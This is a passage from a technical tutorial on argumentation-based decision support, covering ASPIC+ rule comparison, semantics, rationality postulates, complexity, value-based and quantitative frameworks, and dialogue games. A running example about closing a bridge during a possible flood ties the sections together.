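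Two people could therefore agree on every fact, rule and strength and still get opposite decisions from two solvers. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* gives two examples with this pattern of strengths. In one, a professor is snoring in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave but not to professors. The library may deny the professor access under last-link comparison but not under weakest-link comparison (elitist here). Some people favour the last-link result because the dispute is between the two rules about access, so the weakness of the rule about snoring is irrelevant.

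In the other example, a person born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots usually like whisky, but this person loves fitness, and people who love fitness usually don't like whisky. The doubt about whether the person is Scottish seems like it should weaken the conclusion that they like whisky, and under weakest-link comparison it does. The tutorial suggests last-link for reasoning about norms and weakest-link for reasoning about what is true. Chen et al. (2023) leave open whether this suggestion is right.

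The bridge case doesn't fit either recommendation neatly, because r1 is a prediction while r2 and r3 are about what the officer should do. Last-link comparison treats the flood as settled if any undefeated argument supports it, however weak the prediction. Elitist weakest-link comparison accounts for the doubt, but only by ranking a gauge's reliability against the importance of ambulances, as if these were the same kind of thing. A better method would probably keep the chance of a flood separate from the harm it would do, which labels alone cannot express.

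The democratic version of weakest-link can give a stranger result. If we swap the levels of r1 and r2, the officer trusts the gauge (level 3) but thinks a flood is a weaker reason (level 1) than the ambulance route (level 2). The bridge stays open under last-link and elitist weakest-link comparison, as she would expect, but closes under democratic comparison because r1 is the strongest rule on either side. Her confidence in the gauge then counts for more than her judgement about which reason matters more. Bowers and colleagues use democratic comparison in ABDA-NL, so anyone setting strengths there should check cases where a prediction leads to a decision.

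Even experts can get these definitions wrong. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018; first published in 2013) shows that ASPIC+ behaves well under certain assumptions about strengths. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) found an error in the 2013 proof for the elitist ordering. The original definition used "no stronger than" where the one above uses "weaker than", and the correction restores the strict version, which Prakken had used earlier. The two versions can give different results only if some rules have no ranking relative to each other, so the bridge results still hold.

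Once the service record puts C2 in the knowledge base, all three methods keep the bridge open.

### Grounded and preferred semantics

In state (a), grounded semantics leaves the officer without an answer. Preferred semantics instead shows her the coherent positions she could take. A set of arguments is admissible if none of its members defeats another and the set defeats every argument that defeats one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any further. State (a) has two:

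- {A1, A2, B1, A3}, in which the river floods and the officer closes the bridge
- {A1, A2, B1, B2}, in which the river floods and she keeps it open

The grounded extension is {A1, A2, B1}, which both preferred extensions share. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one preferred extension, and so accepts both closing the bridge and keeping it open, though not together. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every preferred extension. In states (b) and (c), the only preferred extension is the grounded one, so the choice of semantics makes no difference.

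Sceptical reasoning sometimes accepts conclusions that grounded semantics leaves undecided. Suppose either decision would be a reason to warn the hospital, because closing the bridge would cut off its ambulances and keeping it open would put them at risk. Grounded semantics leaves both decisions undecided, so the arguments for the warning that depend on them are undecided too. But each preferred extension contains an argument for the warning, so sceptical reasoning accepts it.

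Whether a sceptical reasoner should accept the warning depends on how sceptical acceptance is defined. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* requires a single argument for the conclusion that appears in every extension. No argument for the warning meets that condition, because the extensions support it for different reasons. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*, by Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues, requires only that every extension contain an argument for the conclusion, even if the arguments differ. Under this definition the officer should phone the hospital, which seems like the right advice.

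Grounded semantics is useful for a decision that one person has to justify to others because it gives a single answer, or the result "undecided" when there is none. That result means the officer's knowledge base doesn't settle the matter and she needs a ranking or another fact. Preferred semantics is more useful for seeing which complete plans are defensible, as long as nobody mistakes one of those plans for the solver's recommendation.

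### Keeping the conclusions consistent

Because the labelling procedure uses only the defeats, nothing in it directly prevents the solver from accepting conclusions that cannot all be true. Researchers therefore check formalisms against rationality postulates, which are conditions that the set of accepted conclusions should meet. Caminada lists three basic ones:

- Direct consistency: the set never contains both p and −p.
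- Closure: if the set contains the premises of a strict rule, it also contains the rule's conclusion.
- Indirect consistency: applying strict rules to the set never produces a contradiction.

The bridge example meets all three easily, because its facts don't contradict each other and its rules are all defeasible. They can be harder to meet when some rules are strict. In one of Caminada's examples, John wears a ring, so he is probably married, but he is also a regular at nightclubs, so he is probably a bachelor. By definition, married people have a spouse and bachelors do not.

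The error depends on which conclusions a rebuttal may attack. Under restricted rebut, which ASPIC+ uses, an argument can rebut a conclusion only if it comes directly from a defeasible rule. "John has a spouse" and "John has no spouse" both come from strict rules, so neither argument can attack the other and the solver accepts both. Unrestricted rebut, which ASPIC- uses, also allows attacks on the conclusion of a strict rule if the argument uses a defeasible rule earlier. The two claims about the spouse then defeat each other and become undecided. But nothing attacks "married" or "bachelor", so the solver still accepts that John is both.

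Adding the contrapositive of each strict rule, which researchers call transposition, solves the problem. The ring now supports an argument that John is not a bachelor, and the nightclubs support an argument that he is not married. Each argument attacks the doubtful inference that the other relies on. Grounded semantics then accepts only that John wears a ring and goes to nightclubs.

Caminada sketches why this works in general for restricted rebut. Suppose the solver accepted an argument A for c and an argument B for −c. At least one of them, say A, contains a defeasible rule followed only by strict ones. Starting from −c and applying those strict rules in reverse produces a new argument against the conclusion of that defeasible rule, and so against A. For A to remain acceptable, some accepted argument must defeat the new one. But the new argument's defeasible rules all come from A and B,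 so whatever defeats it also defeats A or B. Two accepted arguments would then conflict, which the semantics forbids.

Restricted rebut can force people to say things they have no reason to believe. Suppose John says that Bob will attend two conferences, AAMAS and IJCAI, because each has accepted one of his papers. Mary replies that Bob's budget of £1,000 covers only one trip. "Bob will attend both" follows strictly from the claims that he will attend each one, so Mary can't attack it. She has to argue that Bob won't go to AAMAS, or that he won't go to IJCAI, although she doesn't know which he will choose. Caminada thinks this matters little when a program works alone but is a real flaw in a dialogue, where people have to answer for what they say. Bowers and colleagues choose unrestricted rebut for ABDA-NL, citing a study that found it closer to how people evaluate arguments.

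That choice also has a drawback. Suppose John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a tandem, and strict rules state that if any two are on it, the third is not. Under unrestricted rebut with preferred semantics, one extension puts all three on the bicycle. The argument that John rides defeats the argument that he doesn't, which relies on Mary and Suzy riding. The same holds for Mary and Suzy, so the three arguments defend themselves as a group. An emergency service with only two crews could likewise get a plan that sends a crew to each of three urgent jobs. In the tandem example, grounded semantics avoids the problem by accepting only that all three want to ride.

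Caminada lists the combinations of rebut, semantics and rule strengths that guarantee all three postulates. Restricted rebut works with grounded, preferred and several related semantics, and allows some rules to be unranked relative to each other. Unrestricted rebut works only with grounded semantics, and requires the rules to be either all equally strong or all ranked on one scale. Both require the strict rules to be consistent and to include their transpositions.

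ABDA-NL follows this pattern, with unrestricted rebut, grounded semantics and numbered strength levels. For the bridge, the officer therefore has to give both the gauge rule and the ambulance rule a level, even if comparing them makes little sense to her.

Two further postulates, non-interference and crash resistance, concern whether irrelevant information can affect conclusions. They matter mainly when the strict rules include all of classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. For example, John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says it doesn't, and a forecaster predicts rain. "Sugar" and "no sugar" together imply "no rain", and this argument makes the forecast undecided under grounded semantics. The forecast stands under preferred semantics, but not if John and Mary each add that they themselves are unreliable.

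In 2017 Caminada found the available remedies unsatisfying. One deletes every argument that contains a contradiction, but its guarantees are proven only when all rules are equally strong. Another allows rules of different strengths but has weaker guarantees. In an afterword he mentioned a new proposal by Heyninck and Straßer that, as far as he knew, was the first to satisfy all the postulates with both classical logic and rules of different strengths. A knowledge base like the bridge's avoids the problem because it contains only rules about its own subject, so the solver can't use a disagreement about coffee to draw conclusions about the river.

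### The cost of larger knowledge bases

Grounded labelling is fast once the arguments exist, but there can be far too many of them. If a conclusion takes twenty steps and each step can use either of two rules, forty rules produce 2²⁰ arguments, more than a million. Rules with variables add to the problem. "If a gauge near a bridge reads high, close the bridge" needs a separate copy for each pair of gauge and bridge, so 100 gauges and 100 bridges require 10,000 copies. Making these copies is called grounding (unrelated to grounded semantics), and *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025) addresses it with a rule language from database research.

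Wallner's *Reasoning in Structured Argumentation* describes two ways to organise the computation. A solver can build all the arguments first and then label them, or it can work directly on the assumptions and defeasible rules without constructing the arguments. Experiments so far mostly favour the direct approach. But the officer needs to see an argument to object to it, and a tool also uses explicit arguments to explain its results. A practical compromise might be to compute the labels directly and construct only the arguments that somebody asks to see.

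The direct approach suits last-link comparison especially well. Lehtonen and colleagues prove that under last-link, with either ordering, a solver can compute grounded acceptance in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the knowledge base. Their algorithm starts with no assumptions or defeasible rules and keeps adding those the current collection defends. Every round adds at least one, so there can't be more rounds than assumptions and defeasible rules, and the bridge has four of these in total.

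Under weakest-link comparison with the elitist ordering, the same question is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It is hard because a conclusion may have both a strong and a weak derivation, and an attack may defeat only the weak one even though both lead to the same next step. The solver therefore has to track how each argument reached the conclusion under attack, while under last-link it only needs the rule that produced that conclusion.

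Preferred semantics is even harder to compute. Even with last-link comparison, deciding whether a conclusion appears in some preferred extension is NP-complete, and deciding whether it appears in all of them belongs to a class that researchers believe to be harder. The choice of comparison method and semantics therefore affects how long the officer waits.

Lehtonen and colleagues tested their solver, ASPforASPIC, against PyArg, which builds the arguments first. They generated five random knowledge bases of each size and allowed ten minutes for each knowledge base. The tasks used semantics that are harder to compute than grounded semantics. With the elitist last-link method, PyArg solved at most two of the five smallest cases, which had 50 basic statements, and none of the larger ones. ASPforASPIC solved every case with up to 1,200 statements, and took less than 20 seconds on average for those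 with 400 or fewer. It solved more cases within the time limit when strengths were added, probably because fewer attacks succeeded, which left fewer combinations to check.

Random knowledge bases aren't much like the ones people write. These had up to five rules for each statement, half of them strict, and many more conflicts than the baseball case. ABDA-NL rebuilds every argument after each edit, and Bowers and colleagues report that this takes milliseconds for all six built-in scenarios. The researchers also cap the number of arguments and attacks so that a tangled knowledge base can't stall the server. For a decision about one bridge, the officer will spend far longer writing and checking the rules than waiting for the solver. Computation becomes a concern if an emergency service puts every bridge, gauge and road in the region into one knowledge base, or if an agent adds rules faster than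 anyone can read them.

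## Comparing options by goals, values and strength of evidence

Once the service record is in the knowledge base, the solver rejects the only argument for a flood and so recommends keeping the bridge open. This is reasonable as a conclusion about the river but doubtful as advice, because the river may still flood, and leaving the bridge open during a flood would be far worse than closing it unnecessarily.

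### Deciding what to do and deciding what is true

*Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) discusses an old philosophical example: I have to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train will get me there, so I'll catch the 2.30. Somebody could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because there may be another way to get to London, the journey may rule out something they want more, or it may have a side effect bad enough to make them give up the goal. The paper argues that, given complete information, only one set of beliefs is rational, but people who agree on all the facts can rationally choose different goals and actions.

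*A unified setting for inference and decision* (Amgoud, 2012) formalizes this difference. Epistemic arguments support beliefs. Recommending arguments derive a decision from a rule, as a lawyer does from a statute. Decision arguments link a decision to an outcome the decision maker wants or wants to avoid. The solver evaluates all the arguments together. It accepts a belief as true if every extension contains an argument for it. It ranks decisions by the strength of the arguments that survive the evaluation, and never accepts a decision as true.

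An argument for a decision need not conflict with an argument against it. The officer can accept both that closing the bridge keeps drivers out of danger and that it delays ambulances. Amgoud also gives epistemic arguments priority over the others and doesn't allow a goal to justify a belief, which rules out wishful thinking about the river.

In the bridge knowledge base, all the arguments about the decision are recommending arguments. Rules r2 and r3 go straight from a situation to an instruction and leave out what the officer wants to achieve and how much it matters. Rule r2 also applies only if the solver accepts that the river will flood, and no rule covers a night when flooding is possible but not certain.

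### Acting under doubt

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a flood tonight is 0.2. Leaving the bridge open in a flood would cause a loss of 100, and closing it costs 5 whatever the river does. If a closed bridge suffers no further loss, the expected losses are:

- keeping the bridge open: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20
- closing the bridge: 5

The officer should therefore close it. The two options break even at a 5% chance of a flood, so she doesn't need to know whether the chance is 20% or 10%. The labels can't represent this threshold, because the solver rejects `flood_tonight` in state (c) whether the chance is 20% or 2%.

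The knowledge base lacks a rule for acting under doubt, which the officer and the agent can add with two entries:

| Entry | Plain sentence |
|---|---|
| Assumption: `flood_risk` | The chance of a flood tonight is above 5%. |
| r5: `flood_risk ⇒ close_bridge` | If the chance of a flood tonight is above 5%, then normally the officer should close the bridge. |

These entries produce an argument for closing that doesn't use r1, so the missed service doesn't affect it. This argument and the ambulance argument rebut each other. If the officer ranks both new entries above r3, the solver accepts `close_bridge` while still rejecting `flood_tonight`. People often act this way, for example when they insure a house without believing that it will burn down. If r5 and r3 are equally strong, the decision is undecided again.

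Whether r5 should rank above r3 depends on what the cost of 5 includes. If it includes the harm to patients whose ambulances can't cross, the 5% threshold already accounts for that harm, and r3 shouldn't count it again. If it covers only road signs and overtime, ranking r5 above r3 would ignore the patients. If the full cost, including harm to patients, were above 20, it would be better to keep the bridge open. The arithmetic looks the same either way, so the officer has to ask what the 5 includes.

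With expected loss, the officer can weigh a small chance of great harm against a small but certain loss, and see how wrong an estimate can be before the answer changes. But she may not have the numbers it needs. Atkinson and her co-authors, following the philosopher John Searle, object that a ranking of preferences is more often the result of practical reasoning than its starting point. An officer who has never compared a delayed ambulance with a flooded car has no ready figures for either. In an argument, she can record why she chose a figure, and somebody else can attack it, for example by pointing out that the 0.2 came from summer nights. Using the arithmetic to justify a premise, as r5 does, keeps both advantages.

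In *Using arguments for making decisions*, Amgoud and Prade (2012) try to avoid numbers by giving each belief a level of certainty and each goal a level of priority. In their example, the sky is cloudy, which makes rain fairly certain. A walker would prefer not to carry an umbrella, but cares more about staying dry. A pessimist judges each decision by the goals it is sure to meet, so takes the umbrella. An optimist looks for strong arguments against each decision, and leaves the umbrella at home if the certainty of rain is lower than the priority of not carrying an umbrella.

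The two attitudes also lead to different decisions in state (c) of the bridge case. Suppose that keeping people off a flooded bridge has top priority and getting ambulances across comes second. The pessimist closes the bridge, because only closing it guarantees the more important goal. The optimist keeps it open, because there is no undefeated evidence of a flood and closing it is certain to stop the ambulances. The solver's original answer was therefore the optimist's, although nobody had chosen that attitude.

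This method has to place certainty and importance on a single scale, which can give the wrong answer when the stakes are very unequal. Amgoud gives an example with a scale from 0 to 5, in which the lower of an argument's two levels determines its force. An argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 then beats one with certainty 1 and importance 5. The method could therefore rank avoiding a minor inconvenience above preventing a doubtful but catastrophic flood. Amgoud acknowledges that giving certainty and importance equal weight is open to discussion.

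### Goals and values behind the rules

Atkinson and colleagues propose a fuller template for arguments about actions. It extends one of Walton's schemes, which says only that an action would achieve a goal. Theirs has five parts, shown here for the bridge:

| Part | Closing the bridge | Keeping it open |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The river may flood tonight. | The bridge is the only ambulance route. |
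| Action | Close the bridge to all traffic. | Leave the bridge open. |
| New circumstances | Nobody is on the bridge. | Ambulances can cross. |
| Goal | Nobody drowns if the river rises. | Patients get treatment in time. |
| Value | Safety of travellers | Care of patients |

The separate parts matter because each suggests different alternatives. Suppose I am in Liverpool and want to catch the train to London to see a friend who is leaving for Australia. If my purpose is to be in London, I could drive instead. If it is to see my friend, I could go to Heathrow Airport. If it is to honour the friendship, a phone call and an apology may be enough.

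Atkinson and colleagues derive sixteen critical questions from the scheme. These include whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have the stated effects, whether it would harm some other value, and whether another action would promote the same value. The last question is useful at the bridge, where the officer could station an ambulance and a doctor on the far side before closing it. This would provide much of the care that the open bridge was meant to protect. In the knowledge base, the plan becomes an exception to r3, so that once a crew is in place, being the only ambulance route is no longer a good reason to keep the bridge open. She can then close it without ranking r5 above r3. The solver couldn't have generated this plan, because it compares only the options someone has written down.

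*Taking the Long View*, a later paper by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, adds to the scheme reasons that arise after the immediate result of an action. For the bridge, one such reason might be that drivers will ignore the next closure if tonight's turns out to be a false alarm.

Another paper by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, divides practical reasoning into three stages, in which an agent represents the situation, resolves its uncertainty about it, and then chooses an action. The officer can't finish the second stage, because nobody will service the gauge before she has to decide. A rule like r5 lets her choose an action while she is still uncertain.

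### One set of arguments, several choices

Two officers could fill in the table above identically and still disagree about what to do. Bench-Capon gives a similar example about income tax. One person wants to raise it to promote equality, and another opposes the increase because they think enterprise should be rewarded. Each can accept that the other's argument is good and still keep their own, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

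Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* assigns a value to every argument in a Dung framework. Argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and B's value does not rank above A's. Each ranking of the values is called an audience. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* introduces the term "defeat graph" for the attacks that succeed for a given audience, so one set of arguments can have several defeat graphs.

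In state (a), where the gauge is not in question, an audience that puts the safety of travellers first accepts closing the bridge, and one that puts the care of patients first accepts keeping it open. Ranking r3 below r2 would also lead to closing the bridge. But a ranking of values applies to every argument that promotes them, so an officer who puts safety first at this bridge can't put it second at the next one without openly changing the ranking. The drawback is that a value ranking doesn't account for how much of each value is at stake, so if safety ranks first, even a slight danger of skidding defeats an argument about a dying patient.

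Some arguments succeed under every ranking, and Bench-Capon calls these objectively acceptable. Suppose that P and Q promote safety and R promotes care. P attacks Q, Q attacks R, and R attacks P. If safety ranks first, R can't defeat P, so P defeats Q, which is R's only attacker. If care ranks first, Q can't defeat R. R therefore succeeds under both rankings, though for different reasons. An agent that looks for such arguments could tell the officer and the hospital where they already agree before asking them to settle their priorities.

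In the Journal of Applied Logics (2025), Vesic and Yun describe a program called Drama that combines these ideas to advise on treating a patient at risk of blood clots. It collects justifications for the possible treatments and uses critical questions to generate objections. Like the three-stage account, it settles factual disputes before working out which treatments fit which rankings of values, so the doctor would need a separate way to handle any facts that remain in doubt.

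### Scores instead of labels

The labels are also the same for a slightly unreliable gauge and a broken one, since r4 removes the flood argument in both cases. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) can represent the difference. It is a graph of arguments joined by attacks and supports, in which every argument a has a base score β(a) between 0 and 1, its strength before the solver considers any other arguments. A formula then produces the final strength s(a).

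One of the most popular formulas is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, developed for decisions that people map out as issues, options and arguments. It first compares the attackers with the supporters:

g(a) = ∏ (1 − s(b)) over all attackers b − ∏ (1 − s(c)) over all supporters c

A product with no terms equals 1. The result, g(a), is positive if the supporters are stronger together and negative if the attackers are. It then moves the base score towards 1 or 0:

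- s(a) = β(a) + (1 − β(a)) × g(a), if g(a) ≥ 0
- s(a) = β(a) + β(a) × g(a), if g(a) < 0

Suppose "close the bridge" has a base score of 0.5. The flood argument supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the ambulance argument attacks it with a strength of 0.6. Then g = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.2, and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

Now the agent adds the missed service as an attack of strength 0.5 on the flood argument. This halves the flood argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.4. For closing the bridge, g is now (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.2, and the final strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The doubtful gauge still affects the result, whereas it had no effect with labels.

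The result depends on the formula. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes both DF-QuAD and an alternative called quadratic energy, which adds strengths where DF-QuAD multiplies them. From the same starting scores, quadratic energy gives closing the bridge about 0.52 before the missed service is counted. Counting it lowers the flood argument only to 0.64, which leaves closing the bridge at about 0.50. The missed service lowers the score for closing the bridge under both formulas, but when the gauge is in order, an officer who closes the bridge only above 0.55 would close it under DF-QuAD and keep it open under quadratic energy.

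DF-QuAD can also stop responding to new arguments. If the flood argument and the ambulance argument both have a strength of 1, both products are 0 and closing the bridge stays at 0.5, however many arguments anyone adds on either side. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes this difference formally: both formulas satisfy monotonicity, but only quadratic energy satisfies strict monotonicity. Several other formulas exist. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues think the search for a universally best decision-support method is misguided, and recommend comparing the methods' assumptions as well as their results, with help from experts in the field.

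In the example, a strength of 0.40 for closing the bridge suggests keeping it open, although closing it has the lower expected loss. The scores measure how good each argument is, not how much is at stake. Some QBAFs can include the stakes by giving each attack or support a weight, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. Suppose the flood argument has a strength of 0.2, its probability, and a weight of 1 for the loss of 100. The cost of closing has a strength of 1, because it is certain, and a weight of 0.05 for the loss of 5. Then g = 0.2 × 1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15, and the strength of closing the bridge rises to 0.575.

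With one supporter and one attacker, g is the difference between the two expected losses, 20 and 5, divided by 100. With more arguments, this no longer holds. Two separate dangers, each with a 0.2 chance of a loss of 100, have a combined expected loss of 40, but DF-QuAD combines them into a support of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 rather than 0.4.

### What a score hides and where it comes from

An argument in a QBAF is often just a sentence with a number attached. The graph records that the missed service attacks the flood argument, but not whether the attack is a rebuttal or an undercut. It also doesn't contain r1 as a separate entry that the officer could challenge.

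Hidden premises can also make the solver count the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent adds a second supporter, "the flood model predicts high water", also with a strength of 0.8. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, which would be reasonable if the two were independent. But if the flood model takes its data from the same gauge, the second argument adds little. In a structured system, both arguments would contain the gauge reading as a premise, and one exception to the rule about the gauge could defeat both. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) adds scores to one structured system, which offers a way to grade arguments while keeping their assumptions visible.

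The base scores also need a source. Bikakis and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, mention two possible sources, expert assessments and the popularity of an argument, which online debate platforms can measure by votes. Language models can also supply the scores. Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support*, want the scores to reflect the user's preferences as well. These sources measure different things, so a score of 0.8 for the flood argument could mean that the gauge is usually right, that a flood would be serious, or that most people on the council found the argument convincing. The officer needs to know which of these a score represents before she changes it.

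### Evidence for and against each option

All the methods so far end with a preferred option. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that for many important decisions the machine should not recommend one. He asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, tells you the points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. This preference doesn't show that Prudence leads to better decisions. Miller notes that people in one experiment liked the designs that made them think the least.

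He calls the Prudence model Evaluative AI. His main objection to recommendations is that people fixate on them, even when the system explains them, because the explanation covers only why the recommended option is right. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI should support this approach by letting people choose a hypothesis and showing them the evidence for and against it.

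Miller illustrates the idea with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. The system reduces seven possible diagnoses to three plausible ones and lets the doctor explore each. The evidence for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, includes the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding. Its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against the diagnosis. The doctor makes the final judgement.

For the bridge, an agent of this kind would let the officer pick an option and then show her something like this:

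| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Close the bridge | The gauge reads 4.2 m, above the alert level. | The gauge missed its service; ambulances have no other route. |
| Keep it open | Ambulances can cross. | A flood is possible, and the loss would be large. |
| Close it with a crew on the far side | Drivers are safe, and patients there can get some care. | The crew is unavailable elsewhere; serious cases still can't reach the hospital. |

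Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. The bridge meets these conditions, except perhaps the one about time. Miller expects the approach to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well. He also says Evaluative AI doesn't help determine what the people affected by a decision value. The practical reasoning scheme could fill that gap, because using it involves stating the value behind each argument.

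Miller left open how a system should combine the evidence. *From Evidence to Decision* and related work use a statistical measure called weight of evidence, which shows how strongly each item of evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, instead propose QBAFs with weighted attacks and supports. The system ranks the hypotheses by how plausible they are given the evidence. Yin and colleagues regard this ranking as the system's own preferences, which the person can examine and dispute, and not as the decision.

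An advantage of a graph is that one hypothesis can serve as evidence for another. In a medical example from Yin and colleagues, symptoms such as a high fever support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, and the diagnoses in turn support or attack treatments. Every argument starts at 0.5 and every connection has a weight of 1. The O-QuAD formula, which differs from DF-QuAD, gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, 0.31. Yin and colleagues stress that the example is simplified and has no clinical validation. Because the starting scores and weights are all equal, the ranking reflects only the pattern of connections. Every treatment also ends below its starting score, so ranking joint first does not mean that a treatment has strong evidence.

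Yin and colleagues list seven principles that such rankings should satisfy:

1. Monotonicity: adding evidence for a hypothesis, or strengthening it, never lowers the hypothesis in the ranking.
2. Balance: changes to the evidence that cancel each other out leave the ranking as it was.
3. Equivalence: hypotheses with the same evidence for and against them rank equally.
4. Dominance: if two hypotheses face equivalent evidence against them, the one with more or stronger evidence in its favour ranks at least as high.
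5. Robustness: small changes in the evidence or its weights don't cause large or counterintuitive reversals.
6. Explainability: people can find out why one hypothesis ranks above another, and what produced the whole order.
7. Contestability: people can challenge the evidence, its weights and the ranking itself.

They report that O-QuAD and several other formulas satisfy the first four, and argue that the visible graph helps with explainability and contestability. They don't know whether existing formulas guarantee robustness for rankings, and think new ones may be necessary.

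The bridge example shows why this could be difficult. With the ambulance argument at 0.6, lowering the flood argument from 0.61 to 0.59 lowers the strength DF-QuAD gives to closing the bridge from 0.505 to 0.495. If keeping the bridge open is simply the reverse of closing it, this small change is enough to change which option ranks higher. Any formula whose strengths vary smoothly will have such tipping points, but an agent could at least report that the options are nearly tied and which score would have to change, and by how much, to reverse their order.

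## Asking why and answering objections in dialogue

An officer who sees that the solver has accepted `-close_bridge` will probably ask why and may object to the answer. The labels and defeats contain what she needs, but only a trained reader could find it. A dialogue game presents the same result in the form of a conversation, with rules for which moves each party may make and when the conversation ends.

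### The Grounded Discussion Game

Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, designed a game whose outcome matches grounded semantics, the cautious method that the solver uses for the bridge. He wanted people to be able to play it with an advisory program, to find out why the program gave its advice and whether it could meet their objections. A proponent defends one argument and an opponent doubts it. There are four moves:

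- HTB ("has to be the case"): the proponent claims that the solver must accept an argument. He opens with the main argument and later uses this move to answer challenges, each time with an argument that defeats the challenge.
- CB ("can be the case"): the opponent challenges the proponent's most recent argument that she has not yet conceded, using an argument that defeats it. She claims only that nobody can rule her argument out.
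- CONCEDE: the opponent agrees that one of the proponent's arguments has to be the case. She makes this move once she has retracted every argument that defeats it, or straight away if there are none.
- RETRACT: the opponent gives up a challenge, once she has conceded an argument that defeats it.

The opponent must concede or retract as soon as the rules allow. The proponent has the burden of proof, so if either player repeats an earlier argument, the game ends and the proponent loses. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the main argument.

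In state (c) of the bridge example, the knowledge base contains the missed service but not yet r5, the rule about acting under doubt. A game about keeping the bridge open takes six moves:

1. The proponent claims that B2 has to be the case: the bridge is the only ambulance route, so the officer should keep it open.
2. The opponent replies that A3 can be the case: the gauge reads high, so the river will flood, so she should close it.
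3. The proponent claims that C2 has to be the case: the gauge missed its last service, so r1 does not apply.
4. The opponent concedes C2, because nothing defeats it.
5. She retracts A3, because she has conceded an argument that defeats it.
6. She concedes B2, because she has retracted its only defeater.

Caminada connects the game to the labels by proving that the game is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the proponent wins a game about an argument, that argument is in the grounded extension. Completeness means that for every argument in the grounded extension, the proponent has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does.

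Soundness holds because the opponent's last three moves repeat the labelling procedure. She concedes an argument when all its defeaters have been ruled out, just as the solver accepts one, and retracts an argument when she has conceded a defeater, just as the solver rejects one, so even a careless opponent can't concede an argument that the solver would not accept.

Completeness depends on the proponent choosing his replies well. Suppose all the rules in state (c) are equally strong, so that the ambulance argument (B2) and the flood argument (A3) defeat each other. When the opponent raises A3, the proponent could legally reply with B2 again, since it defeats A3. But he would then lose for repeating an argument, even though the solver accepts B2, so losing a game doesn't show that an argument fails.

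Caminada solves this by numbering the arguments. An accepted argument gets 1 if it has no defeaters, and otherwise one more than the highest number among its defeaters. A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted defeaters. In the bridge example, C2 gets 1, A3 gets 2 and B2 gets 3. If the proponent always replies with the lowest-numbered argument available, the numbers keep falling until the opponent has to concede something, so the players never put forward the same argument twice. Each argument then appears in exactly two moves, once when a player puts it forward and once when the opponent concedes or retracts it. The older Standard Grounded Game can need exponentially many moves to establish the same result.

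In practice, "undecided" means that neither side in the game can establish its case. In state (a), where nobody has mentioned the service or ranked the rules, a proponent of closing the bridge can answer the ambulance argument only by repeating himself. A proponent of keeping it open has the same problem with the flood argument.

Some other games lack one of the two guarantees. In *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025), the parties construct arguments as they talk. The procedure is sound but not always complete, because the construction can loop forever. A person using such a system could therefore not get a justification even though one exists.

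Bowers and colleagues keep the structure of Caminada's game in ABDA-NL but drop the turn-taking. The user clicks "Explain" on a conclusion and sees the proponent's argument, which expands to show its premises. The challenges appear below it, each marked as a rebuttal or an undercut, with the replies below them. If a ranking has blocked an attack, as in state (b), the tool lists the blocked argument. It reports a deadlock like the one in state (a) as a cycle. An officer in a hurry can go straight to the objection she had in mind. The advantage of taking turns is that she has to state an objection before she sees the answer.

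*Applications of Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, 2025) describes CONSULT, a system that helps patients manage their conditions. CONSULT turns readings from wearable sensors, clinical guidelines, health records and the patient's preferences into arguments. A solver finds the acceptable arguments and inserts them into prepared sentences. A chatbot then gives the patient the recommendation and answers follow-up questions, although it supports only some of the moves in the full design.

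Winning a discussion does not make its conclusion true. Caminada writes that argumentation theory yields conclusions that people can defend in rational discussion. In a later chapter, *Argumentation semantics as formal discussion* (2017), he extends this to other semantics, each corresponding to a different type of discussion.

### Choosing the right kind of conversation

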